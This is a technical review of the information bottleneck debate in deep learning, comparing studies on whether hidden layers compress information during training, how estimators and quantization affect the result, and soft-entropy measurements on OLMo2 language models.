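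Saturation remains the likely cause of the loss in the tanh network. If the activations span −1 to 1, the 256 values are about 0.008 apart, and every weighted sum above roughly 3.1 rounds to the top value. In the 2017 analysis, all sums above 1.68 shared a bin.

The number of bits decided how much there was to see:

- At 32 bits, hardly any information was lost between layers.
- At 4 bits, more of the tanh layers could be told apart, and the plots resembled those of 2017. The last hidden layer has three neurons, and three neurons with 16 values each have exactly 4,096 possible states, one per input pattern. At 8 bits they have nearly 17 million.

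The 4-bit networks were also slightly less accurate. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that the coarse bins in earlier studies discarded information that the networks were using. This inference is reasonable, though coarse rounding may also have made training harder.

They also varied the bins on ordinary, unquantized networks. With tanh and 30 bins, they reproduced the 2017 plot, with two phases in every layer. With 100 and 256 bins, the estimates rose and fewer layers could be distinguished, but the phases remained visible in the layers that were distinguishable. With ReLU and 100 bins, they reproduced the critics' result. With 30 bins, the ReLU estimates violated the data processing inequality because the information about the label no longer fell steadily from layer to layer. The plots for the 8-bit networks looked much like those for 256 bins.

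### One charge cleared and one upheld

These experiments contradict the claim that compression appeared only because analysts binned the activations. In the 8-bit tanh network, rounding is part of the network's own computation, and the last hidden layer still lost information late in training. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the initial results "were not artifacts of binning".

The 8-bit result shows only that a tanh network can lose information in the way the 2017 plot suggested if its arithmetic is coarse enough. The 2017 network ran at ordinary precision, and nearly all of its layers kept their 12 bits. Even at 8 bits, the compression that the 30-bin estimate had shown in the earlier hidden layers did not appear in the exact measurement.

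There is now better evidence that compression is not general. Quantization-aware training resets the range for each layer at each epoch, so the objection that the critics used a single range of bins does not apply, and the ReLU layers still did not compress on this task. A poor estimator cannot explain the result either. Lorenzen and colleagues admit that they had hoped to resolve the controversy but instead confirmed that whether compression occurs depends on the network.

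ReLU does not always prevent compression, however, even when information is measured exactly. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues trained a network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 neurons to 8, 4 and 2. Averaged over 20 runs, its ReLU layers compressed slightly at around epoch 1,500. The two-neuron layer limited its accuracy to about 90 percent. Networks without such a narrow layer reached about 95 percent or more. Two of these, one of them convolutional, had no bottleneck at all, and the information in their hidden layers stayed near its maximum throughout training, so the exact measurement was uninformative for them.

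Nothnagel and Geiger object that even the 8-bit values can be unreliable. A layer of eight neurons with 256 values each has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and they calculate that a reliable entropy estimate could take about 10³⁵ samples. The objection matters for MNIST, where Lorenzen and colleagues treated the available images as if they were all the digits anyone could write, so their values are exact only for those images. The objection does not affect the 2017 task, because its 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs.

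### Infinitely wide networks

Randomness in the starting weights offers another way to make the information finite. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, imagined training infinitely many networks on the same data, each with its own random start. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, its output becomes a linear function of its weights, and training can be described by a formula. Across the whole collection, the output Z for an input x at training time τ then follows a normal distribution,

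p(z|x) = N(μ(x,τ), Σ(x,τ)),

with a mean and covariance that can be computed. An observer who sees an output without knowing which network produced it cannot identify the input exactly, so the information is finite.

To estimate it, they took a batch of N inputs, drew an output zᵢ for each, and averaged

ln [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ) ].

This is a lower bound on the information and cannot exceed the natural log of the batch size, which is 6.9 nats for their batches of 1,000. They applied it to normally distributed artificial data, for which the best possible trade-off is known, and to telling odd from even MNIST digits. The activation functions were ReLU and the error function, an S-shaped curve like tanh.

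At the end of training, the information about the input was finite and quite small. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi therefore describe the collection as compressing its input strongly, but they are referring to this final level. The information did not decline during training, so there was no compression phase. According to Geiger's summary of the plots, late overfitting on the artificial data appeared as a gain in information about the input and a loss of information about the label. If training stopped at the best moment, the networks came close to the optimal trade-off over a wide range of settings.

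The result is notable because one of the two authors had co-written the 2017 paper, and because this setting suits part of that paper's argument. The diffusion account treated random weights as noise between input and representation, which they are for an observer who does not know which network produced an output. But the test leaves out other parts of the account. Training follows the exact gradient, so there are no random batches and no diffusion. The measurement covers only the output. And in this limit the relative change in the weights vanishes, so the clusters that explain compression elsewhere have little chance to form in the hidden layers.

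### The conflicting findings side by side

Geiger's review listed 20 studies or pairs of studies up to 2020. Six reported compression, five reported none and nine had mixed results. Some of the conflicts run against the simple rule that tanh compresses and ReLU does not:

- Yu and colleagues saw no compression in a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, which flatten at both ends. They used a kernel-based substitute for entropy.
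- Wickstrøm and colleagues, with a related method, saw compression with both tanh and ReLU in almost the same MNIST network that had divided the critics and Noshad's group.
- Nguyen and Choi could calculate the information exactly, because their neurons switched on and off at random with known probabilities. They saw no compression on the 2017 task, even when the training objective rewarded it.

In more recent work, whether compression appears still depends on the method. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) repeated the comparison with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. With ordinary binning, only tanh showed compression, whereas Chelombiev's adaptive bins had also shown it with Swish. When they replaced the horizontal axis of the information plane with a new quantity, all five showed compression.

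That quantity is based on synergy, which they measure for N input features X₁, …, X_N as

I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y) ],

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the features except Xᵢ. In the example of the two coins, the synergy is 1 bit if the label records whether the tosses agree, and zero if the label is simply A. Because the new axis no longer shows I(X;T), a leftward movement on it does not confirm the 2017 claim. Westphal and colleagues also still use bins, having judged other estimators too slow to run throughout training.

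The table lists the main studies roughly in order of publication. "2017 task" means the task with the 4,096 patterns. The activation functions are those of the hidden layers.

| Study | Network | Activation | Source of finiteness | Estimator | Did hidden layers compress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby | Small, 2017 task | tanh | 30 fixed bins | Counting | Yes |
| Saxe and colleagues | Small, 2017 task; larger, MNIST | tanh, ReLU | Fixed bins; noise in the analysis | Counting; kernel density | tanh yes, ReLU no |
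| Noshad and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | tanh, ReLU | Bins and random buckets | EDGE | Yes, with both |
| Goldfeld and colleagues | Small, 2017 task | tanh, ReLU, linear | Noise in the network | Sampling with known noise | tanh at low noise, linear yes, ReLU hardly |
| Chelombiev and colleagues | Small, 2017 task | tanh, ReLU and others | Adaptive bins; adaptive noise in the analysis | Counting; kernel density | tanh yes; ReLU in some runs, and on average with weight decay |
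| Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi | Infinitely wide | ReLU, error function | Random starting weights | Lower bound from batches | No phase (output only) |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | Small, 2017 task | tanh, ReLU | 8-bit quantization | Exact counting | tanh in the last hidden layer, ReLU no |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | Narrowing to 2 neurons, MNIST | ReLU | 8-bit quantization | Counting over the dataset | Slightly |
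| Butakov and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST | Leaky ReLU | Noise in the network | Entropy estimates on compressed data | No clear large-scale phase |
| Westphal and colleagues | Small, 2017 task | tanh and four others | Bins | Counting | tanh only (final layer shown) |
| Nothnagel and Geiger | Binary, four datasets | Step function | Activations of 0 or 1 | Counting | Yes, in most experiments |

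The most stable result is also the narrowest, covering only small tanh networks on the 2017 task. These networks compress under fixed bins, adaptive bins, assumed noise and 8-bit rounding, at least in a layer near the output. This fits the view that their activations cluster at the ends of the tanh curve. The result does not hold when the bins are fine enough to separate saturated activations, or when the weights are kept from saturating the neurons.

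Whether ReLU networks show compression depends on the estimator, the starting weights, weight decay and sometimes the width of the layer. It doesn't depend consistently on how the information is made finite, since the table includes results with and without compression for binning, noise and quantization. Few of the exact-counting results that show compression involve wide layers, because the information in those layers stays at its maximum.

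Partly for this reason, some researchers now use other measures. Spiridonov and colleagues studied nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured the share of the variance in a layer's input that a simple decoder can recover from the layer's output. This score depends on the decoder, but it does not become infinite or stay fixed at the logarithm of the dataset size. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

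Much of this loss came from the architecture. The score was lower where a layer had few outputs relative to the number of directions in which its input varied. To isolate the effect of training, they compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape that received the same input. Training raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others. Because they studied finished networks, the comparison cannot reveal a compression phase during training. It also does not support the idea that training generally makes a layer discard more of its input than a random layer would.

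## Whether noise causes compression and compression causes generalization

According to the 2017 account, the randomness of the training batches causes measured information to fall, and this fall is largely why networks do well on new data. Either causal claim could be false even for a network that does compress. The first tests used the small tanh networks in which compression appears most reliably.

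### Training without random batches

Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with both stochastic gradient descent and full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from the whole training set. Full-batch training has no randomness after the weights are initialized, so the weights cannot diffuse. The two methods still produced similar curves on the information plane. The tanh networks compressed strongly under both methods, while the ReLU networks did not compress under either.

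So the compression in these tanh networks does not need random batches. This is expected if saturation causes the compression, because the weights grow with or without them. The link between batch size and the onset of compression in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis may have a simpler explanation. Smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, so the error falls and the weights grow in fewer epochs. The full-batch result does not show whether noise adds to compression in other kinds of network.

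The 2017 paper tied compression to the transition from drift to diffusion, when the average gradient becomes smaller than its standard deviation. Saxe and colleagues found this transition in every network they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that did not compress. It even appeared in a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, whose first weight only grew.

An example with one weight reproduces the transition. Suppose a single weight w predicts two examples with targets 1 and 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The two gradients are then w − 1 and w − 3. At w = 0 they are −1 and −3, with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. At the best value, w = 2, they are 1 and −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is still 1. The ratio of the size of the average to the standard deviation has dropped from 2 to 0, but under full-batch training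 the weight doesn't move because the two gradients cancel. A low ratio is a sign that training is close to a minimum, and it occurs with or without diffusion.

Saxe and colleagues also rejected the theoretical argument, because a wide spread of weights across training runs does not imply a large H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the activation T, within any single run. Suppose half of all training runs produce a network that copies a fair coin toss and the other half produce one that reverses it. The weights then have 1 bit of entropy across runs, and someone who sees an activation without knowing which network produced it learns nothing about the toss. But within either network, the activation determines the toss, so H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) is 1 bit. The 2017 information planes show these within-network values, calculated for each network separately and then averaged over runs.

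### Compression and generalization come apart

To test whether compression is linked to generalization, Saxe and colleagues used a setting in which they could calculate both exactly. A "teacher" network generates the data by multiplying Gaussian inputs by fixed random weights and adding noise as strong as the signal. A "student" network with linear layers learns from a sample of these data. Its true error on new data can be calculated from the distance between its overall weights and the teacher's. The information in its hidden layer also has an exact formula if one assumes Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 on the activations.

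Information about the input never fell in either of two student networks, although one generalized well to new data and the other overfitted badly. The network that overfitted did lose information about the label. The paper reports 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 100 training examples for both. The only stated difference is that the network that generalized trained on full batches and the other on batches of five, which is unlikely to explain such different outcomes. The paper notes that overfitting in linear networks is worst when the numbers of inputs and examples match, so one of the published numbers may be a misprint.

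For the opposite case, they returned to the 2017 task and trained tanh networks on 30 percent of the data. These networks overfitted modestly but compressed substantially. The results fill all four cells of a table:

| | Does well on new data | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| **Compresses** | tanh network, 2017 task, standard training set | tanh network, 2017 task, 30% of the data |
| **Does not compress** | ReLU network, 2017 task; first linear student | Second linear student |

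With these measures, compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the wider literature and describes the causal link between the two as ambiguous.

The bottom row is weaker evidence than the top one because the students' weights grow while the assumed noise stays the same size, so the measured information is almost bound to rise. The ReLU network with fixed bins had the same problem. The top row does not, and it is consistent with the 2017 paper's finding that networks trained on 5 percent of the patterns lost information about the label as they compressed.

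The table also cannot establish what compression contributes to a particular network, because its entries differ in more than compression. The tanh network trained on little data, for example, might have overfitted even more without compression. A better test is the run with weights kept near orthonormal, which removed most of the compression without changing the task or architecture and did not reduce accuracy.

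### Ignoring part of the input

It still seems obvious that a network must sometimes ignore part of its input, because responding to inputs that are pure noise will make its predictions worse. Saxe and colleagues therefore changed the teacher so that only 30 of the 100 inputs affected the output, and measured the student's information about those 30 and the other 70 separately.

Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose steadily, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell as the student kept learning from the relevant ones. Total information about the inputs showed no compression phase.

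A single neuron is enough to see how the total can hide such a fall. Let T = aR + bS + Z, where R is a relevant input, S an irrelevant one and Z the assumed noise, all independent and with a variance of 1. Then

I(R,S;T) = ½ log₂(1 + a² + b²),

I(S;T) = ½ log₂[(1 + a² + b²) / (1 + a²)].

| Weights | Information about both inputs | About R alone | About S alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.79 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
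| a = 3, b = 0.5 | 1.68 bits | 1.52 bits | 0.02 bits |

The neuron has almost stopped reflecting S, yet its total information has doubled. The information about S can also fall without the network reducing its weights on the irrelevant inputs. If b stays at 1 while a grows to 3, for example, it falls to 0.07 bits because the stronger signal from R masks S.

The experiment supports the intuition behind the bottleneck theory that learning a task can involve suppressing information irrelevant to it. But the suppression happened during fitting, not in a separate later phase, and it did not show up on the horizontal axis of the information plane. Detecting it requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant, and this is usually not known for photographs.

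The student-teacher setting is also unusual because all inputs have the same variance, so no direction in the input varies more than another. Saxe and colleagues note that in real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, but they did not test this. Task structure may also affect whether ReLU networks compress. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Gabrié and colleagues, who saw compression with ReLU when the task contained both relevant and irrelevant information.

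### A classifier that discards nothing before its last stage

If hidden layers had to lose information about the input for a network to classify well, a network whose hidden layers cannot lose any should classify badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built such a network in *i-RevNet* and trained it on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Each block splits its activations into two halves, x and x̃, and computes

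new x = x̃,

new x̃ = x + F(x̃),

where F is a stack of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. F itself can merge inputs, but the block as a whole cannot. Suppose that F squares its argument and the halves are 5 and 2. The new halves are 2 and 5 + 2² = 9. To undo the step, one reads off the 2, squares it and subtracts the result from 9, which gives back the 5. Most image classifiers also shrink the image between blocks by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced this step with a reshuffling that moves neighbouring values into separate channels and loses none of them.

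| Network | Can its hidden layers lose information? | Parameters (millions) | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | Yes | 26 | 24.7% |
| RevNet, 56 layers | Yes | 28 | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet (a) | No | 181 | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet (b) | No | 29 | 26.7% |

The larger i-RevNet matched the ResNet but had about seven times as many parameters. At a similar size, the invertible network made 1.5 to 2 percentage points more errors. Jacobsen and colleagues expected further tuning to reduce this difference. When they ran version (b) backwards from its last invertible layer, they recovered the validation images with a relative error of about three in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

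The injectivity results imply that an ordinary tanh network or language model almost surely keeps its whole input as well. The i-RevNet guarantees this for every setting of the weights and provides a practical way to compute the inverse. It loses information only at the end, where it averages over image positions, applies a ReLU and projects onto the classes. Some loss there is unavoidable, since a class label contains little information about the individual photograph.

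The hidden layers still drew images of the same class together, relative to other classes, without making them indistinguishable. At each depth, Jacobsen and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the activations for 100 of the classes, one that separated classes with flat boundaries and one that copied the label of the nearest training example. Both became more accurate with depth, as they did in the ResNet. In the final layer, about 200 directions were enough to separate the 100 classes almost as well as the full representation did. This result counts against the claim that hidden layers must lose exact mutual information with the input, but it is compatible with the claim that clustering helps. A measurement with coarse bins might well have recorded compression.

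### Generalization bounds based on compression

The strongest argument for a link is mathematical. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed that the generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the n training examples, is with probability 1 − δ at most

√[(2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, point out that the proof was incomplete and that the formula fails when the layers leading to T learn from the same examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had found a counterexample in which a network memorizes its training set.

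A lookup table is a simple case of this kind. Suppose it gives the correct label for each of 10,000 training inputs and the label 0 for everything else, and the two possible labels are equally common. Its output has at most 1 bit of information about the input, so the formula limits the gap to 1.7 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The actual gap is about 50 points, because the table makes no errors on the training set and is wrong half the time on new inputs. A small I(X;T) limits how many groups of inputs a representation can distinguish, but the rule that assigns inputs to those groups can still be closely fitted to the particular training sample.

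Kawaguchi and colleagues proved two bounds to replace the formula. The first is for layers fixed independently of the training examples, for instance layers trained earlier on other data. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most

√[(I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n].

I(X;T|Y) is the surplus, I(X;T) − I(T;Y). Unlike I(X;T), it can be zero in a network that predicts perfectly. The new formula also doesn't put the information term in an exponent, as the old one did. With 12 bits and 10,000 examples, the main term is 0.45 in the old formula and about 0.03 in the new one.

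The second bound is for layers that learn from the training set. It adds a term:

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n],

again without the smaller factors. Here φ is the function computed by the layers up to T, and S is the training set. I(φ;S) measures how much this function depends on which examples happened to be in the sample. For the lookup table it is enormous, because the table contains thousands of its training inputs, and the bound correctly promises nothing. The bound may use whichever layer gives the lowest value. Early layers usually have a large surplus but depend little on the training set, and for late layers it is the other way round.

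The theorems assume independent examples, a bounded loss, and finitely many possible inputs and layer functions, as on a digital computer. They also cover binned activations, but the bound then includes a penalty equal to twice the largest change in loss that could result from passing the binned values to the rest of the network. This supplies the step that was missing from the argument that binned information can lead to a generalization guarantee. Wider bins lower the information but raise the penalty, so one cannot keep improving the bound just by widening the bins.

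Compression in this sense is one way to ensure a small gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues say it is not necessary. The theorems also do not imply that training compresses anything. In the 2017 tanh network, the exact surplus stayed at about 11 bits throughout training, so only the binned version of the bound could have improved as the layers clustered.

To test whether these quantities predict the gap in practice, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on 15,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10. They varied the depth, weight decay, batch size, training subset and starting weights, and estimated the information by assuming noise on the activations. The lowest surplus of any layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in loss, and the sum of the two terms in the bound had a correlation of 0.85. However, the rank correlation was almost as high for the information about the input alone,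 averaged over layers (0.85), as for the sum (0.86).

These correlations are less impressive next to others in the paper's appendix. The training loss alone had a correlation of −0.84 with the gap between training and test loss, so networks that fitted their training images poorly tended to have smaller gaps. Networks with smaller gaps also tended to make more errors on the test images (a correlation of −0.59). Some of the 540 networks had barely learned the task, with training accuracy as low as 54 percent. In this collection, a compressed representation predicted a small gap, which does not imply good performance.

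The estimates are also far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. For the network with the lowest test loss, the smallest sum of the two terms was about 21,500, more than the number of training examples. That makes the main term of the bound about 1, which an error rate cannot exceed anyway. The estimates are this large partly because the estimator gives an upper limit. If the 15,000 images are treated as equally likely inputs, no layer can have more than 13.9 bits of information about them, yet the estimates run to thousands. They are therefore not accurate measurements in bits, though they may still be useful for ranking networks.

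Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect the added term to a different kind of compression by proving that I(φ;S) is at most the average number of bits needed to write down the network's weights in a suitable code. A network with a short description therefore depends only weakly on its sample. Because the best code for the weights is unknown, they propose the prequential regret as a substitute. To compute it, one trains on a growing part of the data, adds up the log loss on each new block of examples before training on it, and then subtracts the final network's log loss on all the examples.

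The regret had correlations above 0.9 with the generalization error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of this agreement follows from how the regret is computed. Each block is new to the network when its loss is recorded, so the regret consists largely of test losses from earlier in training. The regret also concerns the compression of weights and labels, so a high correlation does not show that hidden layers discard their input.

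According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers generalized better when the activations in their late layers varied in fewer dimensions. Like the i-RevNet, this supports the idea that the arrangement of the activations matters for generalization, but it is a correlation and cannot show which causes the other.

### Binary networks measured within reliable limits

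Nothnagel and Geiger tested the link in their binary networks, where each neuron in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. This step function has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so during the backward calculation they treated its slope as 1 for sums between −1 and 1 and as 0 elsewhere.

For a layer with k possible patterns, the plug-in estimator needs on the order of k²/(log k)² examples. By this rule, about 800 examples are enough for seven binary neurons and 10,000 for ten. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore measured only the smallest layers, although on the 2017 task they included layers of eight and ten neurons, which break the rule. They could have avoided the problem on that task by counting over all 4,096 input patterns instead of only the fifth set aside for validation.

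They trained 375 networks on the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, varying the architecture and the strength of weight decay. They measured compression as the percentage drop from a layer's highest information to its average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. In most experiments, the drop was at least 25 percent. In one MNIST network, the information in the last hidden layer ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had settled on roughly one pattern per digit.

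This is good evidence that binary networks lose information during training. It is weaker evidence for a separate compression phase, because the measure is positive whenever information peaks before training ends. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the peak came in the first epoch, so the early rise in information about the input seen in the 2017 plots was missing. Random starting weights give binary neurons varied patterns, whereas small random weights leave tanh activations bunched in a few central bins.

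They then computed rank correlations between each layer's final information and the network's validation accuracy within each group of similar networks. The table shows how many layers had each result, using a 5 percent significance threshold.

| Dataset | Less information, lower accuracy | Less information, higher accuracy | No significant relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 3 | 2 | 1 |
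| FashionMNIST | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Compression went with worse accuracy in 12 of the 19 layers and with better accuracy in four. But six of the 12 are weak evidence against compression. Four come from networks where an earlier layer's width was varied from two to ten neurons. Two binary neurons can produce only four patterns, too few to tell ten classes apart, so in those networks low information and low accuracy had to occur together. The other two come from the layers that were too wide for reliable estimates. Without these six, compression went with worse accuracy in six layers and with better accuracy in four.

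Nothnagel and Geiger explain the mixed result by the two ways a representation can become simpler. It can lose irrelevant detail, or it can lose information the task requires, as happens when strong weight decay keeps a network from learning. The sign of a correlation then depends partly on which strengths of weight decay the experimenter includes. If accuracy rises and then falls as weight decay gets stronger, a range of weak settings and a range of strong ones can give correlations of opposite sign. The effect of weight decay on the information was also inconsistent. In one group of MNIST networks, stronger weight decay raised the information about the input and lowered accuracy, which Nothnagel and Geiger found surprising and left for future work.

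## The two-phase claim applied to language model pretraining

The network behind the 2017 training plots had 282 connections. Conklin and colleagues looked for the same two phases in OLMo2 language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They chose OLMo2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

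Conklin and colleagues compare this stage to making an MP3 file, which saves space by leaving out frequencies that people can hardly hear. They argue that a language model keeps the information that helps it predict the text that follows and discards the rest, and that by the end of training it does this almost optimally.

### The soft-entropy estimator

Sorting every neuron's activation into bins, as in 2017, takes too much memory when a layer has thousands of neurons. Conklin and colleagues instead used soft entropy, which Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis, introduced as a cheaper relative of binning. For one layer, it works as follows:

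1. Each position in the text has an activation vector. Divide the vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random directions and take the cosine of the angle between the vector and each of them. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Turn the cosines c₁, …, c₁₀₀ into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax: wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/ε). The temperature ε sets how strongly the closest directions dominate.
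4. Average the weights over all positions and take the entropy of the result as a share of its maximum, log 100.

To get the information about the input, they repeat step 4 for each group of positions that share an input label. They average the resulting entropies, weighted by how common each label is, and subtract that average from the entropy for all positions. They calculate the information about the output the same way, using output labels. The value for the whole model is the average over its layers.

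In principle, the input is everything the model has read so far, and the output is everything that follows. But a long passage almost never occurs twice, so there would be almost no groups of positions to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore use short labels, with the current token as X and the next token as Y. They also use sequences of two, three and four tokens on each side. The output label can extend beyond the next token because, during training, errors on later tokens also change how the model computes activations at earlier positions.

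### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

The measurements used 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text, with at most 512 tokens of context. With single-token labels, the 7B model's information about the next token rose early in training and then held steady, while its information about the current token slowly fell. This decline began as the prediction error was levelling off, as in the 2017 account.

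When the labels were three or four tokens long, the information about the output fell too. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the text that follows one position also precedes a later one, so a model can hardly compress one without the other. This explanation is plausible, but the path differs from that in the original theory, where compression preserves the information about the output.

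The 32B model also expanded and then compressed. The 1B model expanded, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line that Conklin and colleagues treat as the limit of optimal compression. They suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress such complex data.

Other models make this threshold uncertain. In the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on much less text, the 1.4B model went through both phases, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues think the 6.9B model was undertrained. In the thesis, Conklin had already found late compression in five runs of a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters. Five runs of BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words, showed no overall compression.

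Conklin and colleagues also measured 75 finished open-weight models, and most of them lay near the line. For 47 models from six families, they compared the measurements with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
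| Ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

In the last row, the label records whether raters preferred or rejected a response. The ratio is the paper's measure of how close a model's compression is to optimal.

### The temperature as a bin width

Soft entropy is finite because the analysis adds noise that the network does not have. If the weights in step 3 are read as probabilities, the result is the mutual information between a label and one of the 100 directions, drawn at random with those probabilities. For vectors of length 1, exp(c/ε) is proportional to a Gaussian curve with variance ε in the distance between them, so the temperature plays the same role as the noise variance in the kernel density estimates of Saxe and colleagues. In the thesis, Conklin similarly compares the scale of the softmax to the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate.

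A small example shows what the temperature can do. Suppose there are only two reference directions and two equally common tokens. One token's vectors are slightly closer to the first direction, and the other's are closer to the second by the same margin. During training, the difference between each vector's cosines with the two directions shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01.

| Temperature | Information before (bits) | Information after (bits) | Measured loss (bits) |
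|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.005 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The activations identify the token perfectly before and after the change in the network, so the exact information stays at 1 bit. But the same change looks like a small loss of information at one temperature and a loss of about half at another.

Conklin and colleagues did not pick their temperature by hand. They used a formula that is approximately

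ε = 1 / √(2d ln m),

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the number of reference directions. For 4,096 neurons and 100 directions, ε is about 0.005. The formula corrects for the fact that random directions become more nearly perpendicular as the number of dimensions grows, which would otherwise make wide models look more uniform than narrow ones. This is a sensible way to compare models of different widths. It does not establish that 0.005 is the resolution at which a model tells tokens apart.

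Conklin and colleagues checked their OLMo2 result in the appendix by halving the number of directions to 50, replacing C4 with two other datasets, and giving rare and common labels equal weight. Both phases were still visible each time. They did not test different temperatures, and by their formula even the change to 50 directions raises the temperature by only about 8 percent. A temperature test matters because it corresponds to changing the bins in the 2017 network, which removed most of the compression. It would take little extra computing time, since most of that time goes into running the text through the model, and one run could serve several temperatures.

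### What direction leaves out

Dividing by length removes the effect of overall scale, so growing activations can't hide compression in OLMo2 the way they may have in the critics' ReLU networks.

But a vector's length may carry information too. Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mostly reflects how frequent a token is. Frequency is still information about which token it is. They also point out that other language research relies on cosines. In the thesis, Conklin acknowledges that models encode meaning in length as well as in angle, and gives speed and memory as the reasons for using angles alone.

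Direction also depends on where the origin lies. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are about 5 degrees apart. This loses no information, since subtracting (10, 10) recovers the original vectors, but the two vectors now have almost the same cosines with every reference direction. If training adds a common component to all of a layer's activations, soft entropy can register this as compression.

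### The exact values would stay put

The injectivity results imply that the exact I(X;T) for a fixed sample of text is almost surely the same at every checkpoint. The same is true of the exact I(T;Y), which equals the information that the preceding text contains about the output. If both quantities were computed exactly, OLMo2 would therefore stay at a single point on the information plane, as the 2017 network would have.

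The measured values are also much smaller. With 100 directions, the value for any layer can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The highest value for the current token in the finished models was 0.15 of that maximum, about 1 bit. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally common groups of tokens, but the activations distinguish tens of thousands of tokens.

The forgetting in the paper's title therefore means that the directions for different tokens have become harder to tell apart at one chosen resolution, not that information has been lost in the strict sense. Falling binned entropy reflected similar clustering in the small networks. Conklin and colleagues say that they do not claim to estimate "the entropy of a model's true latent distribution", only a value for a particular sample that is useful for comparisons. This is a reasonable defence of comparing checkpoints on the same text, but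 it does not support calling a model optimally compressed, which requires comparing its values with a theoretical limit.

### The simplified bound

They draw the limit as the diagonal, I(T;Y) = I(X;T), where every bit about the input is also a bit about the output. They note that the true information curve can lie lower, but could not compute it for large vocabularies. For smaller ones, they computed the point where the curve becomes flat, and all the models were far below that point. They therefore assume that the curve follows the diagonal until it flattens.

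The assumption would be right if the current token determined the next one, but it usually does not. Suppose the current token is a fair coin toss and the next token is a copy of it that is wrong 11 percent of the time. A representation that copies the current token carries 1 bit of information about the input and about half a bit about the output, so its ratio is about 0.5. Adding noise to the copy raises the ratio, but never above (1 − 2 × 0.11)², or about 0.61. A perfectly efficient representation would therefore look far from optimal by the paper's measure. Real text probably allows higher ratios when the representation keeps little information about the input, because some properties, such as being in French, nearly always carry over from one token to the next. The maximum ratio is unknown and may differ between models that split text into tokens differently.

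With single-token labels, the diagonal is not a strict limit. The data processing inequality requires the representation to receive its information about the output only through X, but a language model also reads the earlier tokens. In a text with two random tokens, A and B, followed by a repeat of A, a representation that stores only A at the position of B has no information about the current token and complete information about the next one, so it lies above the diagonal.

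Longer labels reduce this problem but introduce another. If every label in the sample occurred only once, each group would contain a single position. The average entropy of the groups would then be the same for input and output labels, and the ratio would be 1 whatever the model had learned. Labels of three or four tokens are much closer to this extreme than single-token labels.

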